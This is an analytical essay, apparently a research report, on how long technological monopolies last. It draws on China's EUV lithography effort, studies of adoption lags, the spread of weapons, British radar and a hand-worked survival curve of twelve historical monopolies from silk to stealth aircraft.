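Hired engineers can help with such problems because much of the necessary knowledge is tacit. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, asked seven experts what China most needed to make its own chip equipment. They rated skilled people about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines combined. People involved in the Shenzhen project told Reuters that it would have been nearly impossible without ASML veterans. ASML can bind them with confidentiality agreements but has trouble enforcing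 these in China. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing its secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing.

Former employees cannot bring the supplier network with them. Zeiss and Trumpf were already world leaders in their fields before ASML's EUV work began, while many of China's suppliers grew out of university laboratories. Even for DUV, Chinese companies make less than 1 percent of the photoresist their country uses, and they have barely started on EUV photoresist. The Chinese government can pay for all of this, and the latest phase of its main chip investment fund has $48 billion. But a single lagging part could still delay the whole machine or leave it dependent on imports.

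ASML, meanwhile, delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025 and, according to 凤凰网, expected to deliver about 65 in 2026 and more than 80 in 2027. Even if China starts commercial production in the late 2030s, it may need many more years to make as many machines as ASML.

China might instead find a way around the monopoly. Researchers at Tsinghua University are in the early stages of work on a particle accelerator that would produce EUV light without tin droplets. Chipmakers everywhere are already improving performance by packaging several chips together, though this makes up for only part of the difference between older and newer chips.

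AI could shorten the development of EUV machines. They run on millions of lines of code, and the AI Futures Project expects that coding agents already help with that work. Better simulations could replace some experiments, and automated laboratories could run the rest faster. ASML can use the same methods, but its lead in years could shrink even if AI speeds up both sides equally. Suppose China has ten years of work left at today's speed. If AI doubled that speed, China would finish in five years, however much ASML improved its machines in the meantime.

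Some of the work would be hard to speed up. Zeiss's mirrors take months to make, and engineers learn whether a machine is reliable by running it in a factory for a long time. If such tasks made up half of those ten years, the work would still take five years even if everything else were instant. Another reader of the AI Futures Project suggested that the chip controls might limit how much AI helps China, by leaving its researchers with weaker AI models than ASML's researchers have.

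## Statistics on how fast technologies are copied

Silk, porcelain, the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft are famous partly because the monopolies on them lasted or mattered, so they can't show how long a typical lead lasts. Economists and political scientists have instead listed many technologies and recorded when each country began to use them. Their averages range from under ten years to more than forty, mostly because the studies measure different things. Hardly any of them record when a rival could make the technology itself, which is what a government worried about that rival would most like to know.

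### How long new technologies take to reach a country

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, trace this research back to a 1957 study by the economist Zvi Griliches. He studied the share of corn land that farmers in different parts of the Midwest had planted with hybrid seed. The share rose slowly at first, then quickly, then leveled off near its ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve. Economists have since found the same shape for many other products.

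One explanation for the S shape is that firms differ, so a new machine becomes worth buying sooner for those with more skilled workers or faster growth. Another is that firms influence each other. News of the machine may spread from users to non-users, much as a disease does. Each new user may also reduce the profit left for the next, which discourages later buyers.

An S-curve shows who has adopted a technology but not how much they use it. Later economists therefore compared countries using quantities such as ship tonnage, kilometers of railroad and electricity produced. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies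 in 139 countries. Fink and colleagues added mobile phone networks, solar and wind power, and electric cars, and found an average of 41 years for 31 technologies.

Each paper builds on the model of the one before it, and the three share much of their data, so the agreement between their averages is weaker support than it looks.

All three papers estimate the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, from how the technology's use grows there. Old records rarely include the date the first telephone or tractor arrived, but they often include how many a country had later. In Comin and Mestieri's model, the logarithm of a country's use contains a term proportional to ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*), where *t* is the current year, *τ* the year of invention and *D* the adoption lag, so *t* − *τ* − *D* is the number of years since the technology arrived. The term grows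 more and more slowly, at a rate inversely proportional to that number.

Suppose a machine invented in 1900 reaches one country in 1910 and another in 1940. By 1950 the first country has had it for 40 years and the second for 10, so this term grows four times as fast in the second. An economist with only the figures from around 1950 can estimate the arrival date from the growth, after allowing for each country's income.

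The method often fails on real data. Fink and colleagues kept only 57 percent of their combinations of country and technology. They dropped the rest because the estimates were imprecise or dated the technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. Among those they kept, the median lag is 36 years, but a tenth of the lags are 7 years or less and another tenth are 81 years or more.

Differences between technologies explain about 58 percent of this variation, and differences between countries explain about 28 percent. The two figures overlap because the data cover different countries for different technologies. Even so, the nature and date of a technology seem to matter more than which country adopts it.

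### What an adoption lag leaves out

Adoption lags are measured from invention, so they include years when the technology was little used even in the country that invented it. For solar power, Fink and colleagues start in 1954, when Bell Labs made a silicon solar cell, and find an average lag of 56 years. Most of the world went without solar panels for half a century because they were too expensive to compete with other sources of electricity, not because of secrecy or embargoes. For electric cars, they start with a General Motors prototype from 1973, although people were driving electric cars before 1900. An earlier starting date would make the 37-year lag far longer.

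Comparing when two countries reached the same level of use comes closer to measuring one country's lead over the other. Fink and colleagues note that Vietnam reached the 1980 American level of personal computer use in 1994, 14 years later. This lag excludes the years between the invention and its first use in the United States. But a country can catch up in use by importing every computer.

Countries usually adopt a technology by buying it from abroad. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, cite an estimate that the seven largest industrial economies did about 84 percent of the world's research and development in 1995. Most other countries get nearly all their new technology from abroad. Fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks reached the countries in Fink and colleagues' sample after an average of two years, the shortest lag of any technology they studied,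 but most countries bought the equipment from a few companies, such as Ericsson, Huawei and Nokia. South Korea and Taiwan adopted extreme ultraviolet lithography as soon as it was commercially useful, but neither can build the machines.

### Whether the lags have shortened

Studies of adoption lags find that newer technologies spread faster. Fink and colleagues report an average lag of 119 years for steam and motor ships, 51 for the telephone, 14 for the cellphone and 6 for the internet. The telephone and the cellphone make the best comparison because they do much the same job. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, finds that countries converge in their use of a technology at an average rate of 4 percent a year, which closes half of a gap in about 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older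 ones.

The size of the change is less certain. According to the abstract of Fink and colleagues' paper, the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. But the paper covers only two technologies from after 2000, third- and fourth-generation mobile networks, and its table lists their average lags as 7 and 2 years. The table gives an average of about 16.5 years for everything invented since 1950, so the abstract probably gives the wrong period for its 15-year figure.

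The way economists choose technologies also exaggerates the trend toward faster adoption. Fink and colleagues, like Comin and Mestieri, concentrated on major technologies that both rich and poor countries have widely adopted. The steamship had more than two centuries to spread that widely, while 4G had only 14 years between its commercial launch in 2009 and the end of the data in 2023. An equally important invention from 2009 that will take sixty years to spread can't be in the sample yet.

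Rich countries are a better guide to rivalry between major powers than the world average. Fink and colleagues' trend line for the 17 advanced economies in the sample implies a typical lag of about 39 years for a technology invented in 1820, 23 years for one from 1900 and 12 years for one from 2000. The lag roughly halved with each century. In developing economies it fell faster, by about 70 percent a century.

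These lines should not be extended far, because together they imply that poor countries received anything invented after about 1980 sooner than rich ones did, which is hard to believe. For technologies invented since 1990, Fink and colleagues find that lags fall much faster, by 5.7 percent for each later year of invention. But that figure is based on three generations of mobile phone network, with only 12 observations for advanced economies. Lags have probably shortened a good deal over two centuries, but the recent acceleration may be specific to mobile phones.

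### Faster arrival, wider gaps in use

Poor countries now get new technologies sooner, but they have fallen further behind in how much they use them. Comin and Mestieri estimate how intensively each country uses a technology once it has arrived, after allowing for income. On average, countries outside the West use a technology about half as intensively as Western countries do. The gap is wider for recent technologies than for those invented two hundred years ago.

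Comin and Mestieri put their estimated trends in the spread of technology into a model of economic growth to measure the effect on incomes. The average Western income was 1.9 times the average income elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, an almost fourfold increase in the ratio. In the model, changes in the spread of technology alone increased the ratio by a factor of 2.9. The slow arrival of technologies outside the West explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and their low use there explains the divergence in the twentieth.

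Countries began getting new technologies sooner, but poor countries fell further from parity with rich ones. The same may not happen between the United States and its rivals, because the gap between them is much smaller. Even so, the result suggests that a short lag does not prove that a leader has lost its advantage.

Mobile networks seem to be an exception. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use 4G at 135 percent of the intensity of advanced ones, but they measure use by how many people live within reach of a signal, not by calls made or data sent. Their model also adjusts for income, so a poor country with the same population coverage as a rich one appears to use the network more intensively.

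### Weapons

Armies adopt new technology sooner than the rest of their countries do. Hariri and Wingender have data on 29 types of weapon from 1816 to 2023. They measure the lag from the year any state first adopted a weapon, so it excludes the years between invention and first use. The average lag was between five and ten years in the United States, Russia and Western Europe, which were usually the first to adopt.

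Each country's average includes the weapons it adopted first, which count as a lag of zero, so the averages understate how long countries took to follow others. For example, a country that adopted a quarter of the weapons first and had an average lag of 7.5 years took an average of 10 years to adopt the rest.

The average also leaves out armed drones and stealth fighters, which are still spreading, so it can't show whether modern weapons have become harder to copy, as Gilli and Gilli argue. The 2025 data exclude warships, ballistic missiles and all nuclear technology. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023*, the journal version, adds ballistic missiles.

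Weapons spread quickly partly because one organization decides for a whole country whether to adopt them. Russia adopted a new repeating rifle in 1891 and within five years had made two million, enough for its entire army. Hariri and Wingender also compare how fast navies and merchants adopted the same technology. In 1779 the British Navy Board ordered copper sheathing, which protects wooden hulls, for its first large warships. By 1786 the whole Royal Navy had it, but only 3 percent of the merchant ships registered with Lloyd's of London did. Thirty years later the merchant figure was only 18 percent.

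Countries also tend to adopt weapons sooner when they face danger. In Hariri and Wingender's statistical comparison, a country that fought a war within ten years of a weapon's introduction adopted it about 2.5 years sooner than otherwise expected. If a neighbor adopted the weapon in those ten years, the country adopted it about 3.2 years sooner. Both estimates account for lasting differences between countries and between weapons. The neighbor's weapon may not be the cause, since two neighbors may face the same enemy or buy from the same supplier. But the pattern makes sense, because a country needs a better rifle more urgently once its neighbor has one. With a civilian technology such as a better loom, a competitor's purchase may instead leave less profit for the next buyer.

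States also had good reason to fear falling behind. Countries that started wars won 89 percent of the time when their arms were more advanced than their target's, and 50 percent of the time when their arms were inferior. Richer and stronger states also tend to have better weapons, so these figures don't prove that the weapons won the wars. When Hariri and Wingender controlled for population, industry and military spending, better-armed countries were still more likely to win, but the difference was smaller.

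A country can adopt a weapon without being able to make it. Hariri and Wingender found that rulers in developing countries often acquired sophisticated arms while the rest of the country was at an early stage of development, according to a summary of their work in JOP Blog's *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*. Many of these rulers must have imported their weapons. Hariri and Wingender's *Jumping the Gun* (2023) likewise found that the weapons governments use against their own people spread from Western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did.

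Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, compared patents held by organizations that serve the military with civilian patents and found no difference in how fast the technologies spread. This result differs from Hariri and Wingender's, but the two are compatible because Schmid studied the spread of technical knowledge, while Hariri and Wingender studied weapons in service. An army can equip itself with a foreign gun in a few years even if the knowledge behind the gun spreads no faster than civilian knowledge.

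### When a rival built its own

The table lists the weapons whose descriptions in Hariri and Wingender give dates for both the first model and a foreign one. It adds the stealth fighter, with the date China put its J-20 into service. Hariri and Wingender do not report an average gap between the first and second makers of a weapon.

| Weapon | First model | Rival's model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective breech-loading artillery | Germany, 1873 | France, 1877 | 4 years |
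| Artillery that absorbs its own recoil | France, 1898 | Germany, 1904 | 6 years |
| Tank | Britain, 1916 | France, 1917 | 1 year |
| Metal monoplane fighter | Soviet Union, 1934 | Germany, 1937 | 3 years |
| Jet fighter | Germany, 1944 | Britain, 1944 | None |
| Stealth fighter | United States, 2005 | China, 2017 | 12 years |

The median time before a rival copied a technology is 3.5 years, similar to the four years the Soviet Union took to match the American atomic bomb and the three Germany took to match Britain's Dreadnought.

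This is a small and uneven sample. Hariri and Wingender mention foreign models mainly where several countries produced them at about the same time, so the table probably makes rivals look faster than they usually were. France built its first tank as Britain's ally, and Germany, their enemy, took a year longer. Some rivals developed their own designs instead of copying. Germany and Britain developed jet fighters separately during the war, and the French breech mechanism worked differently from the German one.

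The gaps therefore reflect how close the leading industrial powers were in weapons development more than how hard it was to copy a finished weapon. They also show no steady trend. The longest gap is the most recent, but one weapon isn't enough to establish that copying has slowed.

### Waves of adoption

Technologies have also spread faster in some periods than in others. Milner and Solstad argue that governments adopt technology faster when power is divided more evenly among states. They followed 20 technologies, including railroads, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured the yearly growth in the amount of each technology per person, which shows how fast its use expanded but not how many years countries lagged in adopting it.

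Their explanation begins with domestic politics. Consumers want new technology, but it threatens established firms, which press the government to block it. A government that expects no trouble from abroad may side with the firms, but one that fears a foreign challenge has more reason to overrule them, because a backward country is easier to coerce. Stalin made the connection in 1931, when he said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten.

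Milner and Solstad express this in a model where, with probability *p*, a country gets into a dispute with another state whose strength could lie anywhere between −*γ* and *γ*. They fight only if each has a reasonable chance of winning, and otherwise the weaker one gives way. The benefit of becoming slightly stronger is proportional to *p*/*γ*, so doubling the range of possible opponents' strengths halves the chance that a small improvement changes the result. When states are closely matched, small differences decide more disputes, so each government gains more from new technology.

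The study measures how evenly power is divided by comparing states' scores on the index of population, industry and military strength that Brow applied to the Soviet Union. When power was less concentrated than average by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, the use of technologies grew by 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.26 percent. At that rate, use doubles in about 12 years instead of 16.

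The relationship is strong, but it rests on less evidence than the sample of more than 80,000 observations suggests. The world has only one balance of power in any year, and it changes slowly, so two centuries contain only a few separate periods of high and low concentration. Something else about those periods could explain the result. Use of a technology also grows fastest, in percentage terms, when the technology is new, so part of a wave of adoption may reflect a cluster of recent inventions. Milner and Solstad found that changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, which makes it less likely that adoption was driving the balance of power but does not rule out a common cause.

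Milner and Solstad also acknowledge that the theory may not hold for the most advanced and sensitive technologies, such as missile guidance systems and the equipment used to make chipmaking machines. Competition makes rivals want these more, but it also gives the leader more reason to withhold them. They expect withholding to be easier when a few states hold most of the power, because those states can agree not to sell. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons even though they were enemies.

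### Why the averages differ tenfold

The averages for countries are about ten times as long as the typical gap between rival weapon makers.

| Source | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Comin and Hobijn | Invention to first use, 166 countries | 45 years |
| Comin and Mestieri | Invention to first use, 139 countries | 42 years |
| Fink and colleagues | Invention to first use, 139 countries | 41 years, from 2 (4G) to 119 (ships) |
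| Hariri and Wingender | First state's use of a weapon to another's, leading countries | 5 to 10 years |
| Six weapons with dated rival models | First model to a rival's own model | 3.5 years (median) |
| Comin and colleagues | Closing of gaps in use between countries | 4 percent a year |
| Milner and Solstad | Growth in use per person | 4.26 percent a year, or 5.6 when power is less concentrated |

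One reason is the starting date, which can change the result about eightfold for a single weapon. A Prussian gunmaker invented the first practical breech-loading rifle in the late 1830s. Soldiers could reload it lying down and fire three to five times as fast as with a muzzle-loader. Prussia adopted it in 1841 but did not issue it to troops until 1848, and for years only a few of Prussia's allies followed. Then Prussia defeated Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866, and by 1870 nearly every state had a breech-loader. The weapon took more than thirty years to spread if we count from its invention, 22 years from its issue to troops, and four from the victory over Austria.

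Another reason is that the averages of 41 to 45 years include many poor countries that had little use for a technology or could not afford it, while the weapons table includes only industrial powers that wanted the same weapons. Among advanced economies, the typical lag for a technology invented in 1900 was about 23 years, even when counted from invention. Comin and colleagues found that countries rank in nearly the same order across technologies, so averaging over more technologies does not remove this difference.

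Counting purchases as adoption has the opposite effect, making copying look faster than it is. If economists recorded when each of the 139 countries could build its own ships, cars and computers, the average lag would be far longer than 42 years, and many countries would have no date at all. The short lags for recent technologies are especially misleading, because global trade lets a country buy in two years something it may never be able to make.

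## Why some monopolies lasted longer than others

China may have kept mulberry silk to itself for three thousand years, while the United States held its monopoly on the atomic bomb for only four. Few researchers have directly studied why some monopolies last longer than others. In his thesis on radar, atomic weapons and stealth aircraft, Brow concluded that secrecy matters less than how well a state fits a new technology into its strategy. A comparison of twelve monopolies also found that secrecy is a weak cause, but suggests that the strongest causes are instead how long rivals had no contact with the leader, how long they did not try to copy the technology, and what they had to obtain once they did try.

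### British radar and Brow's ranking

Brow wrote for American planners who were about to spend at least $18 billion over five years seeking a new technological edge. He compared four variables, including "systemic integration", or how well a state built a technology into its forces and plans.

Radar gave the shortest advantage of the three. The German physicist Heinrich Hertz discovered in 1886–87 that objects reflect radio waves. In 1904 Christian Hülsmeyer demonstrated a device for preventing ship collisions, using it to detect a barge on the Rhine. Few people were interested, and governments spent almost nothing on the idea until after the First World War.

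Britain returned to radar in 1935 because its leaders feared German bombers. Robert Watson-Watt of the National Physical Laboratory had been looking into a radio "death ray". While showing that it would not work, researchers found that aircraft disturbed radio waves. This led to Chain Home, a network of early-warning stations. By December 1940 Britain had spent about £5 million on Chain Home and a companion system for low-flying aircraft, roughly half the price of a battleship.

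Germany had better radar. Its Freya sets, ready by 1938, used much shorter waves than the 12-meter waves of Britain's Chain Home and located aircraft more accurately. But neither side understood what the other had. In 1939 a sympathetic German scientist sent the British a letter describing German radar, and the service ministries called it disinformation. That summer the Germans sent a Zeppelin to listen for British signals, but it failed to identify Chain Home. Brow gives two explanations, which are hard to reconcile. In one, the receivers were set for short waves and missed Chain Home. In the other, the Germans detected the long waves, but General Wolfgang Martini could not believe that anyone would use them for radar. A Luftwaffe survey of British air power in July 1940 did not mention the radar network.

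Britain's advantage was its system for using radar warnings. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding linked the radar stations to a central command, which sent up fighters only when a raid was coming, so they did not have to patrol around the clock. Each German unit relied on its own radar. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) blame rivalry between the German services, since the navy had worked on radar from the early 1930s without telling the air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected approaching British bombers, but no fighters took off to meet them.

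Brow estimates that the British advantage lasted about nine months in 1940, during the Battle of Britain. But he also says the main German bombing campaign began in mid-July, less than six months before the end of the year, so by his own account nine months is too long.

Brow concludes from the three cases that integration matters most, followed by an unstable political context. He ranks industrial capacity lower because any state in such a race must already have it. He also ranks security low because spies and countermeasures soon undo it.

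This order does not fit even Brow's own cases well. The atomic bomb gave a longer advantage than radar, although he found integration less important for the bomb. Political instability does not explain the difference any better. Brow considers a world with several great powers less stable than one with two, yet radar's advantage, which came in the less stable world, was much shorter than the bomb's.

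Brow also measured military advantage rather than the time a rival needs to make a copy. Germany had its own radar throughout, so Britain never had a monopoly, and its advantage ended when the Germans learned to use their radar for air defense. The United States lost its advantage in atomic weapons when a rival copied them, but lost its advantage in stealth when a rival found a way to counter it. Brow's ranking may help a general judge when a weapon will stop winning battles, but it is of little use for estimating how soon a rival could build one.

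### Money and organization

Brow took much of his framework from Michael Horowitz, whose adoption-capacity theory uses two factors to try to explain which states adopt a military innovation. The first is financial intensity, which depends mainly on the price of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The second is organizational capital, an armed force's ability to change its doctrine, training and habits.

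YRIS's *Book Review*, a critical review of Horowitz's 2010 book, describes how he classifies his four cases by how much money and organizational change they require. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require little reorganization, suicide bombing is cheap but requires a lot of it, and battleships fall in the middle on both. Horowitz expects expensive innovations to favor states that are already powerful, and organizationally demanding ones to give the first mover a longer lead.

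The aircraft carrier shows why organization matters. Britain invented it in 1918 but saw it as a source of spotter planes for battleships. The Japanese and American navies turned it into a mobile airfield, as Horowitz recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Most other countries never followed. According to a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of his book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz found that they much preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles.

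The theory is hard to test, because the clearest sign that an armed force could adopt an innovation is that it did. Horowitz tries to avoid this circularity with indirect measures, such as spending on experiments and the time since a country last changed its regime or lost a major war. The time measure assumes that older organizations are more rigid, but an article in YRIS points out that an organization may have grown old because it adapted well. Other critics, in an H-Diplo | ISSF exchange, argue that size would measure a terrorist group's flexibility better than age.

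Horowitz also sets a high bar for success. According to the YRIS reviewer, a navy counts as having adopted the carrier only if it has a full American-style carrier group, which excludes France's smaller carrier. This standard measures parity, which a country can reach long after it makes its first copy.

### Twelve monopolies compared

The table measures each monopoly from the leader's first working example, or the nearest event with a known date, to the first copy by any rival. It leaves out radar because Britain never had a monopoly on it.

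| Monopoly | Starting event | First copy | Years to first copy | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulberry silk | Domestic silkworm in China, about 3000 BC | Khotan, 2nd century BC to 3rd century AD | About 3,000, or 1,100 if the Uzbek cocoons count | Unknown |
| White porcelain | Kilns in northern China, about 600 | Korea, by about the 10th century | 300 to 400 | Unknown |
| Greek fire | First success, about 673 | Arabs, 830s (disputed) | 160, or no copy in 500 | Not in 500 |
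| Gunpowder weapons | Chinese manual, 1044 | The Jin, 1127 to 1221 | 83 to 177 | About 177 |
| Clear glass | Venice, about 1450 | Innsbruck, 1563 | About 113 | About 150 |
| Large mirrors | Venetian guild, 1570 | France, 1666 | 96 | 100 to 118 |
| European porcelain | Meissen, 1708 | Vienna, 1719 | 11 | About 40 |
| Dreadnought | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | 3 | About 5 |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 | 15 to 44 |
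| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3, or 9 months | 8 to 37 |
| Stealth aircraft | First American flight, 1977 | First Russian flight, 2010 | 32 | 49 so far |
| EUV lithography | Commercial use, 2019 | None | 7 so far | 7 so far |

The parity figures are rough. For Meissen, parity is dated to the wave of German factories in the mid-eighteenth century. For both types of nuclear weapon, parity must have come after 1960, when the American arsenal was still far larger. The Soviet Union had 11,320 weapons by 1989, and Brow places parity somewhere between those two dates.

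### A survival curve worked by hand

A survival curve shows the share of monopolies still intact after a given number of years. It starts at 100 percent and falls each time a rival copies one of the technologies. The new share is the old share multiplied by the fraction of the remaining monopolies that survived past that point. EUV, the censored case, counts as a survivor for its first seven years, then leaves the calculation without lowering the curve. Horowitz's book includes a survival model of the spread of nuclear weapons in an appendix.

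The calculation below uses 83 years for gunpowder, because the Jin probably began making the weapons soon after they captured Kaifeng.

| Years | Event | Monopolies still running before it | Share intact after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rivals copy the Dreadnought and the hydrogen bomb | 12 | 10/12 = 83% |
| 4 | Soviet Union copies the atomic bomb | 10 | 83% × 9/10 = 75% |
| 7 | EUV leaves the calculation | 9 | 75% |
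| 11 | Vienna copies Meissen | 8 | 75% × 7/8 = 66% |
| 32 | Russia flies a stealth aircraft | 7 | 66% × 6/7 = 56% |
| 83 | The Jin copy gunpowder weapons | 6 | 56% × 5/6 = 47% |

The median is 83 years, the point at which the curve drops below half. Using 177 years for gunpowder would raise the median only to 96. Treating the EUV monopoly as if it had ended in 2026 would distort the median more, because the curve would then reach exactly half at 32 years.

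The method assumes that a censored case has the same prospects as the others still running at that point. That is a poor assumption here because seven of the eight monopolies that outlasted EUV's seven years began before 1750, and they are no reason to expect EUV to last as long as silk. The median also changes enormously when the older cases are excluded or when the endpoint is parity instead of the first copy.

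| Monopolies included | Median to first copy | Median to parity |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 83 years | About 150 years |
| The seven that began after 1500 | 11 years | About 40 years |
| The five that began after 1900 | 4 years | 15 to 44 years |

Even the four-year figure depends on very few cases. The median also depends as much on which technologies are included as on the period. Bostrom's list of Cold War races and Hariri and Wingender's weapons data supply nine more leads, including those in the satellite and the tank, and none lasted longer than six years. Adding them to the twelve cuts the median from 83 years to 5. The twelve are therefore more useful for explaining why leads differ than for estimating how long a typical one lasts.

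### Contact and effort

Lack of contact seems to explain the most years of monopoly, followed roughly in order by lack of effort, what the rival had to obtain, the movement of skilled workers, industrial capacity, and official secrecy. Countermeasures do not fit in this ranking because they can end a leader's advantage while prolonging its monopoly.

Silk is the best evidence that contact with rivals mattered, since most of China's three-thousand-year monopoly passed before it traded regularly with Khotan. If we count the silk monopoly from the start of that trade, and the gunpowder monopoly from the war between the Song and the Jin in 1125, the median length of all twelve monopolies falls from 83 years to about 32. Japan is the main exception, because it traded with its neighbors for centuries without learning to make porcelain.

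Contact also did little to help rivals who didn't try to make a copy. The next table measures time from a rival's decision to make the technology, for cases where historians can date that decision.

| Rival's effort | Decision | First copy | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine silk | About 552 | Within a few years | Perhaps 2 or 3 |
| French mirrors | 1665 | 1666 | 1 |
| Viennese porcelain | 1717 | 1719 | 2 |
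| German Dreadnought | Late 1905 | 1909 | 4 |
| Soviet atomic bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| British atomic bomb | 1947 | 1952 | Almost 6 |
| Russian stealth fighter | 2002 | 2010 | 8 |
| Chinese stealth fighter | Late 1990s | 2011 | About 13 |
| Chinese EUV machine | 2015 | None | 11 so far |

Most of the difference in length between ancient and modern monopolies disappears when they are measured this way. The range shrinks from 3–3,000 years to 1–13 years.

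The YRIS reviewer raises a related objection, that Horowitz's theory covers which technologies states are able to adopt but not how badly they want them. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies, while South Korea abandoned its program once the United States promised to protect it.

The table includes mostly rivals who succeeded, and failures rarely leave clear dates. Francesco de' Medici badly wanted to make porcelain but produced only a soft imitation. Byzantium's neighbors may have tried for generations to make Greek fire. Rivals usually had to want a technology to copy it, but these cases show that wanting it was not always enough.

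### What the rival had to obtain

Silkworms were the easiest of these technologies to copy because they reproduce, but a rival also needed mulberry to feed them. Zhou and colleagues note that mulberry does not seem to have grown naturally in Central Asia, so the Bronze Age silk growers there must have brought in the tree as well as the insect. Live silkworms let a rival make silk, but not necessarily match the quality of the original. Byzantine growers had the right insect for centuries and still made rougher thread than the Chinese.

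Recipes were less useful without the right materials. French potters had d'Entrecolles's account of Chinese porcelain for half a century before anyone found good French deposits of kaolin, the clay it required. But controlling a scarce mineral did not always protect a monopoly. The United States tried to corner the uranium supply, and the Soviet Union still built an atomic bomb.

Rivals could catch up fastest by hiring the leader's skilled workers. Du Paquier in Vienna and Colbert in France each had a copy within about two years of doing so. But hiring wasn't always necessary, and it didn't always bring quick results. The Saxons made true porcelain without Chinese potters, and China needed about thirteen years to fly a stealth fighter even though it hired engineers from Western companies.

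Supplier networks and large engineering organizations seem to be the hardest things to replace, partly because each engineer now knows only a small part of a complex machine. Ding and Dafoe call a technology "cumulative" when early producers keep gaining from experience and scale, so that later ones face ever higher barriers, as with stealth fighters and aircraft engines. By contrast, they consider machine guns essential to an army but so easy to make or buy that no state can gain a lasting edge from them.

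The atomic bomb fits this explanation poorly. It required mines, reactors and chemical plants that the Soviet Union mostly lacked in 1945, yet the Soviets built them in four years. But much of that work was ordinary construction and mining on a vast scale, which a dictatorship could speed up with more labor. More labor would help China's EUV program less, because the program needs mirrors that only Zeiss has learned to make well enough.

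### Capacity, secrecy and counters

A rival needs some industry to copy a strategic technology. Russia's stealth program stalled when the Soviet economy collapsed, and a poor country could not have built a Dreadnought however much it wanted one. Beyond that minimum, overall industrial strength predicts little. On Brow's index of national strength, the United States scored 0.38 at the end of the Second World War and the Soviet Union scored 0.122 in 1946, but the American monopoly on the bomb was short. Germany's score in 1940 was nearly twice Britain's, but Britain made better use of radar.

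A leader might also stay ahead by growing so fast that its rivals could not afford to catch up. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary of a report on competition in AI, describes 4,000 simulations of a leader and a follower. In 40 to 60 percent of them, the income gap reached a hundredfold and was still growing. The results depend on the feedback loops built into the model, however, and *Decisive Economic Advantage* acknowledges that real leads, including Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors, have always eroded. Among the twelve monopolies, EUV comes closest to the simulated pattern, because ASML's early customers bought too few machines to support a second maker.

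Greek fire is the only good example of official secrecy making a monopoly last. Meissen guarded porcelain almost as closely but lost its monopoly in 11 years, and the Manhattan Project's secrecy did not stop Soviet spies. Secrecy probably works best before rivals know what to look for. It helped hide British radar in 1940, and it kept the Soviet Union from learning how effective early stealth designs were.

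A simple model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of AI competition, suggests why better security adds only modestly to a lead. It gives the follower's catch-up time as ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *δ* is the rate at which the leader's knowledge reaches the follower and *u* is the size of that flow relative to the follower's own research. Halving *δ* would double the time if *u* stayed the same, but *u* also falls, because the follower's own research then accounts for more of its progress. In the study's example, halving *δ* lengthens a 12-month catch-up to only 14.9 months. Secrecy would matter more against a follower that could do little research of its own, which may partly explain why the monopoly on Greek fire lasted.

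Some monopolies looked stronger than they were because rivals had defenses against the technology and so had less reason to copy it, as with Greek fire and large aircraft carriers. Stealth is a partial exception. Russia and China built their own stealth aircraft as well as defenses against American ones, since defenses did not give them the same ability to attack.

### Faster diffusion and slower copying

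Economists find that most new products now reach other countries sooner than they used to, but Gilli and Gilli argue that advanced weapons have become harder to copy. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because some parts of the lag before a technology spreads have become shorter while others have become longer.

News and samples of a new technology now reach the rest of the world almost at once, without the centuries of delay that protected silk. Trade also lets a country use many products without learning to make them. These changes explain most of the fall in adoption lags, but they explain little about how long a rival needs to make its own version. That time appears to have grown for the most complex machines. The efforts that began before 1946 took one to four years from decision to first copy. The two stealth programs took 8 and about 13 years, and China's EUV effort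 has already taken 11 without producing a working chip.

Horowitz expects technologies with a large civilian market to spread quickly, because companies everywhere are working on them, and purely military ones such as stealth to be harder to imitate. EUV is an exception, because it is a commercial technology that no rival has copied. Rivals can't buy either stealth or EUV technology, and have to rebuild a network of specialized makers to produce it.

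AI models have been easier to match than the lithography machines used to make the chips they run on. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to equal the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost, even though American export controls limited DeepSeek's access to chips. R1 was as new and as technically demanding as most modern weapons, but DeepSeek could make up for its shortage of chips with more efficient methods. China's lithography engineers don't have that option, because their machines can't work without the necessary mirrors.

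Rivals may also have copied complex machines more slowly because these machines take longer to develop. Long development times affected the F-22 as much as the J-20. Nothing in the twelve cases suggests that a capable rival would need thirty years to copy a complex technology that the leader could develop in two or three.

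## How long a lead in self-replicating space industry could last

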